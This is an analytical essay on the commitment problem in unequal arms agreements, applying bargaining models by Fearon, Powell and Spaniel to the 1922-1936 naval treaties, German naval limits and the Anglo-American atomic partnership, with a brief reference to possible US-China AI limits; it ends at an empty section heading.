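# Do arms and technology agreements last once the weaker side catches up?

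## Why a promise made from behind may not last

Arms and technology agreements are treaties or looser understandings in which states limit what they build, test, sell or deploy. Many start out unequal because one state is ahead at signing. In 1922, for example, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three fifths the size of the American or British one. Below, "the leader" means the side that was ahead at signing in the capability the agreement covers, and "the laggard" means the side that was behind.

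The weaker side may accept limits because it can't get better terms, then keep to them for some years while its industry and engineers catch up. That reason for accepting the limits disappears at parity, the point at which neither side has a lead that would change the terms it could demand. The weaker side may then abandon the limits. The leader can foresee this when it signs, so it may be unwilling to give anything up in return for the promise. This problem matters for AI because the United States leads China by months, and any limits the two countries agreed on would probably outlast that lead.

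### The commitment problem

Political scientists worked out this logic for wars before anyone applied it to treaties. The usual starting point is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argues that both sides lose something by fighting, so before any war there should be a settlement they would both prefer, and rational governments ought to find it. Sometimes they miss it because each hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. At other times they face a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

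A rising state has good reason to offer its stronger rival a deal, since it wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. Fearon asks what stops it from offering enough concessions, now and in the future, to make the rival prefer peace. It can promise them, but no court or police force stands above states to enforce the promise, and once the rising state is strong, honouring it means giving away something it could keep. Even if the stronger state suspects no malice or secret plans, and both governments understand each other perfectly, they can still fail to reach a deal because the stronger state fears the terms it will have to accept in ten years' time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the same argument to superintelligent AI.

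### How large a shift can the parties bargain over?

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned the argument into a test. Two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Both have a discount factor δ, the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one, so a patient state has a δ close to 1. The whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either state can use force instead of bargaining, which locks in an expected share but destroys part of the stream. M₁(t) is what the laggard can lock in from period t onward, and M₂(t) is what the leader can.

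To keep the peace, the laggard must offer the leader at least M₂(t). In the current period it can hand over everything, which is 1. For later periods it can credibly promise only what remains after it has taken M₁(t+1), because nobody will believe that it would settle for less than it could get by force. Its best believable offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If that falls short of M₂(t), the leader does better by fighting. Since 1 + δB equals B, the inequality rearranges to:

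δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Bargaining fails when the shift in power towards the weaker side in one period exceeds the bargaining surplus. This surplus is what is left of the whole after each side has taken what it could secure alone.

Suppose two very patient states are dividing a prize, and fighting would destroy 20% of it. If they fought today, the laggard would have a 30% chance of winning and the leader a 70% chance. The leader could therefore expect 70% of the remaining 0.80, or 0.56 per period, so any peaceful arrangement must leave it at least that much. The table shows three versions of the laggard's rise.

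| Laggard's chance of winning after the shift | What the laggard could then get by fighting | What it can leave the leader | What the leader gets by fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | A deal exists |
| 55% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Break-even |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 | No credible deal |

In the last row, both sides would still be better off than after a war if the laggard gave the leader 0.60 forever. But the leader cannot rely on a promise to do this, because the laggard will not accept the remaining 0.40 once it can take 0.48.

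For patient states, the condition for bargaining to fail simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the laggard's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. Agreements are therefore more fragile when the leader can use its lead without destroying much. If fighting destroys 40% of the prize, the parties can bargain over a rise of up to about 67 percentage points. If it destroys 5%, they can manage a rise of only about 5 points.

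That matters for treaties, because a stronger side that declines to sign rarely goes to war instead. It keeps building or cuts off the weaker side's supplies, and either course costs far less than a war. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics, so "fighting" can stand for any costly step that turns a temporary advantage into a lasting one. It is doubtful that an arms race does this, since the weaker side may catch up later. The numbers are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for making estimates about any real treaty.

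### Why slow shifts are easier

The table ignores the first period, in which the laggard can hand over the entire prize, because one period hardly matters to a very patient state. It matters more to somewhat less patient states. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning a war will rise from 30% to 60%, and both sides value next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. If the rise takes one year, the leader can get the whole prize for that year and 0.52 of it each year afterwards, a discounted average of 0.544. Fighting would give it 0.56, so it fights. If the rise takes two years, the laggard can hand over the whole prize twice, which raises the average to 0.567. That is more than the leader would get by fighting, so a deal is possible. A slower rise gives the laggard more time to make concessions while they are still believable.

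Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, finds that a relatively slow shift can also cause war if it persists, though the war may come only after some delay. If both states in the example above value next year at 99% of this year, the two-year climb leaves the leader an average of only 0.530, and it fights, even though neither yearly step would fail Powell's test on its own. A deal becomes possible only if the climb lasts at least nine years. On these figures, a deal requires at least a twelfth of the total discounted value to come before the laggard catches up. A gap of months looks too short by this measure when both sides expect the technology to matter for decades.

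The parties to an arms agreement also bargain over a source of power, which may not be true in a plain dispute over territory or money. A state that gives up a weapon today negotiates from a weaker position tomorrow. Powell shows that bargaining need not fail for this reason if each concession shifts the balance of power only a little. It can fail when a single concession causes a large shift. In his model, that shift must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Trading away a few launchers at a time would keep each shift well below that threshold, but a first working bomb might cause a shift large enough to reach it.

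The laggard's rise, treated so far as a given, is often a choice. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not calm a declining one by limiting its own future strength, as states do when they set up demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes. An arms limit on the laggard does this by slowing the shift that would otherwise undo the bargain. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises joint work with Alexandre Debs in which most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, and less often from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the state knows that a dangerous build-up would bring an attack and so does not start building. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is building.

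Verification, or checking that the other parties are complying, catches cheats and also reassures the leader that no large shift in relative strength is under way. Inspectors can count missiles, but the weaker side may close the gap in factories, skills and scientific knowledge that no treaty limits, and so reach parity without breaking any rules.

### Paying for restraint

The stronger side can also offer concessions that remove the weaker side's incentive to arm. William Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models a state that could build nuclear weapons at some cost and a rival that would be worse off if it did. If the rival can credibly threaten preventive war, or if the weapons cost too much, the state does not build and the rival does not have to concede anything. Between these two cases, the rival makes immediate concessions in line with the value of the programme,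 and the state accepts them.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of why such a deal can last. The laggard can insist on 0.24 per period without the weapons and 0.40 with them. Suppose the programme would cost it the equivalent of 0.05 per period, so that building is worth 0.35. If the leader offers 0.36 from the start, the laggard has no reason to build and so no motive to break its promise. The leader concedes three quarters of what the laggard would have gained by arming, before costs, but keeps 0.64, compared with 0.60 against an armed rival. If the leader withdraws the offer, the laggard builds, and both lose their share of the 0.05 they were saving.

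In *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's post on the Duck of Minerva blog about an early version of the model, the leader has to compensate the laggard in every period, under a permanent threat of a weapons programme. The agreement also depends on the cost of building weapons. If building is too cheap, the laggard stands to gain so much that the leader no longer wants to compensate it and may prefer to attack. This is why, in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016), a rising state sometimes benefits when its own nuclear option becomes more expensive.

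Spaniel also identifies two reasons these deals fail. The first is uncertainty. A leader that does not know how far the laggard's programme has gone, or whether it could succeed, may rationally offer too little and accept some risk that the laggard builds. The second is a commitment problem on the leader's side. A laggard that expects to lose its ability to build also expects the concessions to stop once that happens. *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel, 2019) describes a related "window of opportunity": when preventive war is not a credible threat today but will become one later, the laggard must build now or forgo concessions later.

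A treaty limit that strips the laggard of any means of starting again guards against breakout, a fast move from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. But it also removes the leader's reason to keep compensating the laggard, and a laggard that foresees this has grounds to refuse the limit or to build first. Leaving the laggard some ability to return to the race may therefore help hold the agreement together, though it also leaves open the risk of breakout.

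### Why long agreements are hard to sign

Making agreements bind for longer can make them harder to reach, which limits its use as a remedy for promises that fail because circumstances change. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, splits cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, and then live under it, each tempted to cheat while the other complies. A long horizon helps in the second stage, because a state that cares about the future will not give up years of cooperation for a quick gain. But it hinders bargaining in the first stage, because a favourable clause is worth more the longer it will apply, so each side holds out for terms that favour it.

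Fearon models holding out as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer from having no agreement until one gives in. In one of his examples, both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, and his formula gives an average wait of one year. If the discount rate is 5%, the average wait is two years. When the gains from cooperation will run out on a known date, the states settle sooner. A sunset clause, which ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it, might speed up a negotiation for the same reason, since neither side has to treat the terms as permanent.

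The same article has a result on unequal terms that bears directly on catching up. Under Fearon's assumptions, the laggard will comply as long as

rD ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

where r is the discount rate, D the time the other side needs to detect and answer cheating, a the yearly gain from cheating, c the yearly cost of having no agreement, and z the laggard's share of the benefits, which total 1 a year. Take r = 10% and a = 5. A laggard with a fifth of the benefits, for whom the lack of a deal would cost 2 a year, complies if the other side can respond within 3.8 years. Fearon treats a low cost of going without agreement as what makes a state powerful on an issue, so catching up means that c falls. Let it fall to 0.5, and the other side must respond within 1.4 years. Had the laggard held an equal share, the figure would be 2.0 years.

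A ratio limit, which gives the parties unequal shares, therefore depends more on fast detection than a common ceiling, which sets one limit for all. This difference grows proportionally as the laggard gains strength. But a leader with a large advantage may refuse a common ceiling at the outset, leaving a ratio as the only possible deal. Fearon expects bargaining to start again when relative power shifts, and some international regimes schedule renegotiation in advance.

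His model also implies that a study of signed treaties alone would make such agreements look more durable than they are. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously over it, so the treaties that exist come disproportionately from cases where the parties thought they could manage cheating.

### Questions and outcomes

The historical record can test these arguments only if each case faces the same questions:

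1. Who led, and by what measure? Counts of ships or warheads can point one way while quality, or the capacity to build more, points another.
2. What did each side concede? A laggard that received something for its restraint is in Spaniel's situation. One that merely gave way is closer to Powell's.
3. When did the gap close? If an agreement collapsed well before parity, the laggard's catching up cannot be the whole explanation, although the expectation of it might be.
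4. What happened to the agreement?
5. What else could explain that? A new government, a new technology, a third country's behaviour or plain expense can end a treaty without any help from the balance of power.

Power shifts inside states as well as between them. Powell sketches a model in which a ruling faction rejects a settlement that would be good for the country, because fighting improves its own chance of staying in office. A ruling faction could abandon a treaty for the same reason, even if the balance of power between the parties had not changed.

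For the fourth question there are six possible answers:

- **Kept:** the parties stay within the limits after the gap has closed. An agreement that the parties observe until its own expiry date also counts as kept, if parity came before that date.
- **Revised by consent:** the parties change the terms together or replace the agreement with another.
- **Ended by notice:** a party leaves by denunciation, which is formal notice under the treaty's own rules.
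- **Broken openly:** a party exceeds the limits without using the legal exit and does not hide it.
- **Broken in secret:** a party exceeds the limits while claiming to comply.
- **Never concluded:** one side proposes limits, or the two negotiate over them, and no agreement follows.

Taken strictly, Powell's model implies few broken treaties, because a leader that can see the break coming does not sign. The commitment problem should therefore show up mostly as agreements that states never concluded. A treaty that a laggard signs and later breaks suggests that the leader misjudged the shift, could not see it, or thought a few years of restraint worth having anyway. Revision by consent counts against the more pessimistic reading, because the parties found new terms as power moved. Withdrawal with notice is harder to classify. A state that leaves lawfully after parity has stopped honouring the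 old terms, but it has also done what the treaty allowed and given the others time to respond. An agreement that passes through more than one of these outcomes is classified by its state when the gap closed and whatever change came next.

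## The naval ratios of 1922 to 1936

At the end of the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan all planned bigger battle fleets. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and the Japanese parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building such ships, scrap many they already had, and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. Japan accepted a smaller share than Britain or the United States in February 1922, then gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Some writers on AI now use this history as a warning.

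### The Washington bargain

The main limits covered capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which put the first three powers at a ratio of 5:5:3 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The same ratio applied to aircraft carriers, with 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 81,000 for Japan. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years.

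Japanese naval planners doubted that a fleet three fifths the size of America's could win the battle that both countries' war plans assumed. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the navy minister and chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, therefore asked for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific. Article XIX of the treaty barred the United States from strengthening those in the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. Britain accepted the freeze for Hong Kong and its islands east of 110° longitude, which excluded Singapore. Japan accepted it for Formosa, the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other island groups.

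An American fleet crossing the Pacific would now arrive without a forward base. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the freeze assured Japan of superiority off the China coast despite the ratio. So Japan was behind in tonnage, but probably not in the waters it cared about most. The United States also gave up less than its admirals claimed. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, thinks Congress would have refused to pay for the Pacific bases the navy wanted even without a treaty.

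Katō had another reason to sign, since he saw that a mutual limit would shrink the American fleet too (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). American negotiators were reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would need in return for the ratio. The cables removed much of their uncertainty about Japan's resolve, a kind of uncertainty that Fearon names as a cause of failed bargains.

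The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it on or after that date by giving two years' written notice, and one party's notice ended it for all five. The parties also agreed to confer if any of them thought its security had materially changed, and to hold a review after eight years to consider any changes in technology. Each had to tell the others the dimensions and keel dates of its new capital ships and carriers, but none could inspect the others' ships.

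### Geneva and London

The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which diplomats called auxiliary vessels. It only capped each ship at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches. Designers soon produced heavy cruisers as close to these limits as they could.

In 1927 President Coolidge tried to extend the ratio to these ships at a conference in Geneva. Before the talks, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth" unless they accepted 10:10:6. Japan was a lesser obstacle than the quarrel between the British, who wanted 70 cruisers, and the Americans, who wanted fewer and larger ones. The conference broke up over that quarrel.

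The three powers tried again in London in 1930, when the depression gave every finance minister a reason to cut shipbuilding. The Japanese navy wanted 70% of American strength. American senator David Reed and Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out a compromise that came within a quarter of a percentage point of that figure. The tonnages below come from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and the shares are calculated from them.

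| Category | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All auxiliaries | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The low figure for heavy cruisers was the main point of dispute, because admirals on both sides thought those ships essential. To soften its effect, the United States agreed to build slowly. It would have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and could complete the last three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938. Japan's heavy cruiser ratio to the United States would therefore be 72.2% in 1935 and could then fall to about 68%, 64% and 60% over the next three years.

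The London treaty expired at the end of 1936, before the last two steps were due. It also required a new conference in 1935, when Japan's position would be strongest. A Japanese admiral could see from this timetable that his country would never again negotiate from so good a ratio unless the terms changed.

Japan approved the compromise only after a bitter fight. Admiral Katō Kanji, the navy's chief of staff, insisted that honour and safety required a full 70% in cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi replied that refusing would start an arms race Japan could not win. Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to prevail. Six weeks after the final approval, an assassin shot him, and he died of the wound some months later.

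### From 70% to equality

Japan's demands then rose quickly. In 1932, at the general disarmament conference in Geneva, Japan proposed ratios of 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers, and equality in everything else. Within about a year, Katō Kanji wrote in the press that equality of armaments was the right of every independent nation.

By 1934 Japan's official position was that a "common upper limit" on every power's total tonnage should replace the ratio. The Japanese said they hoped the limit would be low enough that Japan itself would have to make substantial cuts. On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936, the Japanese ambassador in Washington delivered formal notice. In his covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he put the end of the ratio system first among Japan's aims. Japan had asked the other powers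 to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Hull (1934) replied mildly for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, expressing regret but accepting that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

The three powers met again in London in December 1935. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued that equal fleets would not give equal security, because a country's safety also depended on its distance from rivals, its coastline, its bases and the territory it had to protect. He said the existing ratio gave each navy the advantage in its own waters, whereas equality would give Japan far more than it needed for defence. The argument had some force, given how far an American fleet had to sail. But the stronger side could have repeated it at every later conference, whatever Japan built, because geography would not change.

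On 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out. Their spokesman blamed the other delegations' "adamant opposition" to a common limit, according to the newspaper report *Japan Withdraws* (Papers Past). In March, Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that limited the size of ships and their guns but not the total size of each fleet. After the old limits lapsed, Japan built the *Yamato*-class battleships, which at 66,000 tons were nearly twice the Washington maximum.

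### Which gap closed?

Japan did not catch up in battleships. The London treaty extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 and required each power to dispose of a few more ships. Japan's remaining listed tonnage was still 60% of the American total.

Japan closed the gap in auxiliary vessels actually built. Hall reports that at the end of 1933, Japan was 600 tons below its London limit and the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. Subtracting these shortfalls from the allowances in the table leaves about 366,000 tons for Japan and 369,000 for the United States. These totals are rough, because such counts depend on how old ships and ships under construction are treated. But they fit Hall's judgement that by 1934 Japan had "effective parity", which it had reached simply by building what the treaties allowed.

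Japan may have been closer to parity with the United States in heavy cruisers than its declared tonnage showed. It declared its eight *Nachi* and *Atago* class cruisers at 10,000 tons each, but they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. If all eight were that much overweight, Japan's heavy-cruiser tonnage was about 132,000, or 88% of the American figure for 1935 instead of 72%.

The gap closed on the American side because the United States did not build up to its treaty limits. A bill of May 1930 would have authorised about 240,000 tons of new ships, at a cost of more than $500 million, to bring the fleet up to the London limits, but Congress did not act on it. On 12 September 1931 the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters that there was no need to build to treaty strength, since no wars were in sight. Six days later the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria. Andrade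 observes that the London treaty gave the United States the right to expand considerably while denying it to Britain and Japan, and that the Americans did not use it.

American industrial capacity remained far larger than Japan's. Even in 1913 the United States had more manufacturing capacity than Britain and Germany combined, and Hall describes Japan's shipbuilding capacity between the wars as limited. Two days before the denunciation, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1934) expressed doubt that Japan could pay for parity. The army and navy already took about 47% of the national budget, and Grew expected the national debt in 1936 to nearly equal a year's national income.

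The United States had also started to build. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration funded 32 warships through its public works programme, and in March 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised 102 more by 1942 but did not fund them. Japan had therefore caught up at the only time it could, and it stood to fall behind again whether or not the treaties continued.

In the sense used here, parity never arrived. Japan demanded equal terms in 1934, and the United States was strong enough to refuse.

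### Why Japan left

Japan signed while weak, like the laggard in Powell's model, but the rest of its record fits the model badly. By 1934 it had a strong fleet, but its strength relative to the United States would probably soon decline. It also had little to gain from an unrestricted race against a country with several times its industry. Hamaguchi's argument of 1930 still held, and Katō Tomosaburō's point that a treaty restrained the richer navy more had, if anything, grown stronger.

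That argument works only if the richer navy would build without a treaty. Grew believed that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build to treaty strength, and twelve years of American behaviour supported that assumption. If so, the treaty was worth little to Japan, because it restrained a rival that wasn't going to build anyway. The Americans, for their part, were confident that they could outbuild Japan, and a State Department adviser wrote that the United States could view the cancellation of the conference "with equanimity". Grew guessed that Japan would never invite a race and would come back with a compromise. Each government thought it could do without an agreement because it misjudged what the other would do.

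The balance of ships also can't explain the size of the demand. The Japanese navy had treated 70% as its requirement since the early 1920s, and the London treaty gave it almost exactly that in auxiliaries. No change in the military balance justified raising the demand to 100% within three years, but politics inside the navy changed in that time. During 1933 the officers who had supported the London treaty had to retire early, and new regulations gave the naval staff control over the size of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule it. In June 1934 officers of captain's rank and above petitioned for the end of the Washington treaty. A Japanese captain told the American naval attaché that no delegate who accepted the existing ratio could go home to live.

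This is close to Powell's description of a faction that rejects a settlement because conflict helps it at home. But Katō Kanji's faction had existed since 1922 and had lost every earlier dispute, so something else must explain why it won this time. American inaction probably helped, because it weakened the moderates' warning that Japan would lose an arms race. The depression and the fight over ratification in 1930 also discredited the moderates.

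Japan's invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 gave the army a leading role in Japanese politics and made control of the western Pacific more valuable to Japan, which now had conquests to protect. It also undid the wider settlement reached at the Washington conference, which had produced a nine-power pact to uphold equal access to trade with China as well as the naval treaty. In February 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, warned that violating one of the treaties would endanger the rest. After that, allowing Japan a bigger navy would have looked like a reward for the invasion.

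Status explains the form of Japan's demand better than any military calculation. The same captain hinted in 1934 that Japan might be content with its existing total tonnage if the others conceded its *right* to build what it felt necessary. British officials discussed a similar formula, in which Japan would receive "equality of status" and then declare a voluntary limit. Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office thought this could work only if moderates who wanted a higher ratio for prestige were in charge in Tokyo. He expected no wording to satisfy the navy with the opposing faction in control. If he was right, an equal legal limit that Japan voluntarily stayed below might have kept it in the system in 1930, when Hamaguchi was in office, but probably not in 1935.

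According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, governments in the 1920s believed that cutting arms spending would help bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s, deficit spending, including on warships, was reviving growth, fastest in Japan. This change in the economics of shipbuilding would have weakened the treaties even if relative strength had stayed constant. So would Britain's wish for more cruisers to meet threats in Europe that the three-power limits did not cover. British negotiators shocked the American delegates when they presented their figures in June 1934. The Americans had been so focused on Japan that they had not foreseen a British claim.

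Japan's progress in closing the gap in auxiliary ships seems to have given it the occasion to seek new terms and some of the confidence to do so, while the factional struggle inside the country decided which terms it sought. If the winning faction had lost, the government might well have accepted a somewhat better ratio, as it did in 1930.

### The rising power that got equality

The United States was also catching up under the same treaty. In 1922 Britain still had the larger battle fleet, and the treaty let it keep 580,450 tons of capital ships against 500,650 for the United States, but the United States had the industry to overtake it. Britain conceded equality at the start. By 1936 American naval strength had grown to match Britain's and in many respects exceed it, and neither country had tried to escape the limit.

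Hall argues that the treaties let Britain give up its supremacy with little friction, under the name of parity with the United States. But the two countries quarrelled badly over cruisers in 1927, and Britain depended on American trade and goodwill in a way that it did not depend on Japan's, so the comparison can't show that equal terms alone preserved the agreement. Still, the United States stayed in the agreement after receiving an equal share, while Japan, which received three fifths, left.

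### Imposed and negotiated limits on Germany

The victors imposed Germany's original limits without negotiation in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which restricted its army to 100,000 men and its fleet to 108,000 tons. German designers worked around the naval terms with the "pocket battleship", a ship of nominally 10,000 tons with heavier guns than the Washington treaty allowed on cruisers. By the summer of 1933, reports of secret rearmament were reaching Paris.

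In October 1933 the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, proposed a compromise under which Germany would reach equality in types of weapon in stages over eight years, under international supervision. Within hours Germany announced that it was leaving the disarmament conference and the League of Nations. Hall finds that the real disagreement was over timing, since Germany wanted to start rearming at once and the other powers wanted no German rearmament during the first stage.

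Germany's consent then required larger concessions. In July 1934 British officials sounded out the French about a German fleet of 178,000 tons. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Britain accepted a German fleet 35% the size of its own. Applied to all of Britain's allowances under the Washington and London treaties, that comes to about 420,000 tons, nearly four times the Versailles figure. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes the agreement as effectively dismantling the naval clauses of Versailles. The two governments adjusted it in 1937 to allow Germany two more heavy cruisers, and Hitler denounced it in April 1939.

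Consent made less difference than one might hope. Germany had cheated on limits it never accepted, and it also abandoned limits it had freely negotiated, less than four years after agreeing to them. But the 1935 ratio is a weak test, because it allowed more ships than German yards could build in that time, so Germany gave up little by observing it. Hall thinks the agreement did nothing to restrain the German navy. He suggests that it accidentally helped Britain, which knew the German fleet's target size and so could put more money into aircraft instead of building battleships against an imagined fleet.

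Japan offers better evidence because its limits did constrain it. Its government had agreed to the ratio, scrapped ships and kept to the battleship totals for the whole term. It gave two years' notice before leaving, which other navies could use to prepare. It also appears to have cheated on cruisers, much as Germany had cheated on Versailles. Consent seems to have done more to make Japan's exit orderly than to keep it honest. That consent came from the cabinet and was not shared by Katō Kanji, whose faction later took over the navy. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, he swore that war with America had begun.

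### Coding the agreements

We list the Washington treaty twice because Japan and the United States were each catching up with a different leader. We count the 1927 Geneva talks and the common upper limit proposed in 1935-36 as agreements that were never concluded.

| Agreement | Who led, and by what measure | What each side conceded | Did the gap close? | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
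| Washington, 1922: United States and Japan | United States, in capital ships and industry | Japan took 60%; the United States scrapped ships and froze its Pacific bases | No | Ended by notice, 1934, with effect from the end of 1936 | Factions, Manchuria, status, public spending |
| Washington, 1922: Britain and the United States | Britain, in ships afloat | Britain gave up supremacy; the United States gave up its building programme | Yes | Kept | British dependence on American goodwill |
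| London, 1930: United States and Japan | United States, in allowances and industry | Japan took 69.75%; the United States delayed three heavy cruisers | In ships built, by about 1934; not in industry | Apparently broken in secret on cruiser tonnage, then expired | American underbuilding, as well as the causes above |
| Versailles naval limits, 1919 | The victors, in every measure | Germany disarmed under compulsion | No | Broken in secret, then replaced with British consent | No agreed exit, a new regime, weak enforcement |
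| Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | Britain, in ships and shipyards | Germany took 35%; Britain dropped the Versailles limits | No | Ended by notice, 1939, though the 1935 terms called the ratio permanent | Hitler's wider break with Britain |

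## The American atomic monopoly, 1943 to 1958

During the war, the United States promised Britain that they would keep sharing atomic work afterward, but it stopped sharing in 1946. Here the stronger party broke the agreement, whereas Japan had been the weaker party when it left the naval treaties. Also in 1946, the United States offered the Soviet Union a plan for international control of atomic energy, which Soviet leaders rejected while their engineers worked on a bomb. By 1958 both Britain and the Soviet Union had atomic and hydrogen weapons, and the United States was exchanging weapon designs with Britain.

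### The wartime promise to Britain

Britain was the first country with a concerted atomic bomb programme, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the period written partly for its lessons about AI. But Britain had more pressing wartime uses for its resources, so it paused the programme and joined the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner, sending its experts to work there.

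Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on terms for atomic cooperation in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which the Atomic Archive reproduces in full, neither country would ever use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would share what they knew. The two countries would share knowledge of how to build and run large plants only under special arrangements approved by a joint Combined Policy Committee, and only where that helped to finish the bomb quickly. Because the Americans were paying far more, Britain let the US president decide what share it would get of any commercial benefits after the war.

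The Quebec text left open whether military sharing would outlast the war. Roosevelt and Churchill settled that in September 1944, in a note they initialled at Hyde Park. "Full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so neither government could end it alone. But few people knew of the note. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy. Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, notes that a trusted officer flew it out to him.

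### How the sharing stopped

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Little came of it, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, a State Department official. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the American negotiators doubted that they should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also said that the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register a new agreement, and that publicity could harm the talks on international control.

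Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help. He said the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" meant basic science and had never covered the design of plutonium plants. The November memorandum was vague enough to allow this, but his reading is hard to reconcile with the Hyde Park note, which mentioned military purposes.

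Congress wrote this reluctance into law in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. Section 10, in the Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), barred the United States from exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. An American who passed such data to Britain to give it an advantage faced up to twenty years in prison. International agreements could override the act only if they were treaties approved by the Senate or if Congress approved them after the act passed. The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements, which the president had made in secret, met neither condition.

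According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement. That may be true, but by April 1946 British negotiators were already complaining that they weren't getting the information they needed. The administration knew about the wartime promises and had stopped honouring them months before Congress acted.

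Britain's weak position had a lot to do with this. It had already delivered its side of the bargain by stopping work at home and sending its scientists abroad, so it had little left to withhold. In Spaniel's models, the leader stops making concessions once the laggard loses its ability to build, and something close to that happened here. The Americans also had a reasonable fear of leaks. Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

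Britain still had one piece of leverage, its uranium. Under an interim deal of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada agreed on new terms, known as the Modus Vivendi, and the United States consistently got most of the ore after that. Britain got little in return. The Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but Arneson concedes that they were more restrictive in practice than the British would have liked. The new terms also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right of consent over the use of the bomb.

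### Why the sharing resumed

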